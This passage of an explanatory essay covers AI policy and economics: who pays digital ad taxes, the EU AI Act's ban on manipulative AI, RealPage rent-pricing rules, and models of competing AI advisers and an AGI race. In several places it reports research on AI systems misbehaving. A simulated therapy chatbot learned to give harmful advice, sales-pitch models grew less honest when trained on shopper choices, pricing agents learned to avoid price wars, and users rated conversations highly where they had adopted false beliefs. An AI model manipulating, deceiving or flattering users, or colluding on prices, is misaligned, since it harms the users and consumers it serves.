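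Critics usually object that small advertisers and users end up paying the tax. After Austria introduced its tax, Google added a 5% fee to bills for ads shown there. A 2019 Deloitte study for CCIA, a technology industry group, predicted that consumers would bear 55% of a similar French tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the companies it targeted about 5%.

A platform that adds a fee to advertisers' bills may still bear the cost itself, because advertisers can lower their bids. Suppose two shops value a click at $1.00 and $0.80, so the first wins and pays $0.80. With a 5% fee, the second shop can bid only about $0.76 without overpaying. The winner then pays $0.76 plus a 4-cent fee, which is still $0.80, and the platform loses 4 cents. If the second shop doesn't notice the fee and still bids $0.80, the winner pays $0.84. Deloitte's prediction could be far too pessimistic for ads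 sold by auction, as long as advertisers account for the fee. The platform could still make up its loss by showing users more ads.

Maryland tried to stop companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that this violated the companies' right to free speech.

### What the European ban on manipulation covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.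 When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, it did not propose changing the bans.

The simulated therapy chatbot that learned to give harmful advice to the most receptive 2% of its users would probably meet these conditions. A pushy ad that persuades someone to overpay for shoes probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small and, according to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Under guidelines the Commission published in February 2025, the ban can also cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The dishonesty in the experiments with sales pitches and court cases also arose in training without anyone intending it.

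Proving a violation could be hard. A regulator would have to show that an AI system changed someone's decision, and even advertisers rarely know whether an ad has done that.

The law changes the payoff through fines, which since August 2025 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a banned technique would earn a large company 1% of its turnover, the maximum fine outweighs the gain when the chance of paying it is more than one in seven. Smaller fines may not deter companies. Internal documents reported by Reuters in 2025 showed that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, while the scam ads with higher legal risk brought in about $3.5 billion every six months.

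### American rules on pricing software

American authorities have concentrated on competitors that share software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, accusing it of using competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software raised rents by about $25 a month for each affected flat. They also found that landlords with the software cut rents more than others when demand was weak, so a complete ban would cost some tenants money.

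RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Its software may no longer recommend rents using competitors' private data, which made it easier for landlords to avoid undercutting one another. Any private data it trains on must be at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies. Landlords can still buy a program that predicts demand.

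Two states have gone further:

- **California.** Since January 2026 it has been illegal in any industry to use or supply a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends.
- **New York.** Since December 2025 landlords may not set rents with software that coordinates them using several landlords' data, even if the data are public. RealPage has challenged this law in court as a restriction on speech. Under a separate law, in force since November 2025, sellers that use a shopper's personal data to set a price must say so next to the price.

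None of this clearly covers the separate pricing programs that learned to avoid price wars in simulations, since they shared no private data and made no agreement. It is also unclear whether two shops that rent the same language model "share" a pricing algorithm. Regulators could instead restrict how sellers set prices, much as batch auctions restrict how shares are traded. Since 2011, for example, Austria has let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time.

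### Steering research

Governments could also fund better research instead of discouraging worse research. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) analyses when this makes sense, but for a different problem, the effect of AI on jobs and wages. In its model, how good an invention is for workers depends on whether it makes their labour more valuable, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the cost of the goods involved goes to labour. For example, a company might be indifferent between two inventions that would each add $10 million to output, even if one raises the pay of care workers and the other puts warehouse workers out of a job. The first is better for workers under the model.

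The case for steering is stronger when the welfare system is inefficient, because the government can't easily compensate the people who lose out. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering becomes more useful up to a point. After that it becomes less useful, and the government should redistribute more money instead. Any remaining steering should focus increasingly on people's well-being and less on their productivity.

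This applies to adversarial AI only by analogy. A government would favour inventions that add value over those that take it from rivals, and it would face the same difficulty of telling them apart in advance. The case for steering may be stronger in one respect, because redistribution can compensate a firm that loses $10 million to a rival's AI tool but can't recover the $4 million spent building the tool.

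Public research budgets are far too small to outbid Meta or Google, but governments can also steer AI by making success at useful tasks easier to check, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that public money had supported for decades. Its developers could measure their progress in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict unpublished protein structures. Neither the archive nor the contest required anyone to choose which company or method to support.

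### Can rival advisers keep each other honest?

Competition might protect users even if no single AI system is aligned with their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favors good treatment, other things being equal, but also favors prescriptions of its sponsor's drug.

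Suppose two companies sell competing drugs, and each has a model that can show a doctor evidence about which is right for a patient. The patient gains 10 points from the right drug and 6 from the wrong one. Each model's score is the patient's gain, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug or minus 3 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. If the first company's drug is right but the doctor is about to prescribe the second's, the first model would score 6 − 3 = 3. Revealing the evidence raises that to 10 + 3 = 13. When the second company's drug is right, the second model can raise its score in the same way, so the doctor learns which drug is right in either case.

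This works because the companies' biases cancel out, so the average of the two models' scores is exactly the patient's gain. The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

*| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u | ≤ ε*

Here *u* is the user's benefit from a decision, *U₁*, *U₂* and so on are the providers' benefits, the weights *w* are at least zero and sum to one, and *c* is any constant. *ε* is the largest gap for any decision in any circumstances. Collina and colleagues proved that when the condition holds, a user who consults all the models does at most 2*ε* worse than with one perfectly loyal adviser. This version of the result assumes that a loyal adviser could tell the user everything needed to choose well.

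The proof extends the reasoning in the drug example. Suppose the user is doing worse than that. If any provider switched to perfectly loyal advice, the user would gain. Since a weighted average of the providers' benefits closely follows the user's, at least one provider would gain from the switch too. The situation therefore can't be an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its behaviour.

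A bias that all the providers share doesn't cancel out. If both companies' models also get 2 extra points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, no mixture of the two removes the bias against exercise. In the formula *ε* is then 1, so the doctor could lose up to 2 points. Adding a health insurer's model with a bias of 4 points against drugs would remove the shared bias, because one-third weight on the insurer and two-thirds on the drug companies gives 2 × ⅔ − 4 × ⅓ = 0. Providers of chatbots that carry advertising may share a bias in the same way as the two drug companies. They favor different boots, but all of them gain if the user buys some.

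Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 moral dilemmas, then asking it again with 100 reworded versions of the instructions. Measured against the original judgements, the best weighted mixture of the 100 versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. With real people's film ratings, the mixture reduced the error by about 75%. But the researchers chose the weights using known preferences, and a simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. In small simulated markets, adding a second provider often helped the user considerably.

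The theory also assumes that users draw correct conclusions from what the models tell them. A second version of the result, in which users pick one model after a trial period, requires them to know which model serves them best, and people often don't. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. El and Zou trained models on the choices of simulated shoppers who couldn't inspect the products, and the models' sales pitches became slightly less honest. Competition seems most likely to help users who can check what they are told, such as doctors with access to the evidence.

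### More developers and a faster race

More competitors could also make AI development more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes into speed, much as five firms competing for a fixed prize spend more in total than two. When there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer in a catastrophe.

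Limiting companies' computing power doesn't always make the race safer. In the model, giving each company more resources makes the race safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that mergers could help, and so could a company's credible promise to go slower, because its rivals would then slow down too.

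Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about promises by single companies, because in his model rivals slow down only partly when one lab slows down alone. Three competing labs in the model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison comes from the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

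Competition can also make companies too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), companies sometimes release AI too early to beat their rivals, and sometimes hold back so that a rival will take the risk of releasing it first.

These models are compatible with Collina and colleagues' result because they are about how fast companies develop AI, while the drug example is about what finished systems tell their users. A policy could therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. If two of the doctor's advisers merged to slow the race, the doctor might lose the one with a reason to reveal the truth. A publicly funded developer, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider, might avoid this trade-off. It would give users another adviser with different interests, and in their model it makes the race safer if it puts safety ahead of speed.
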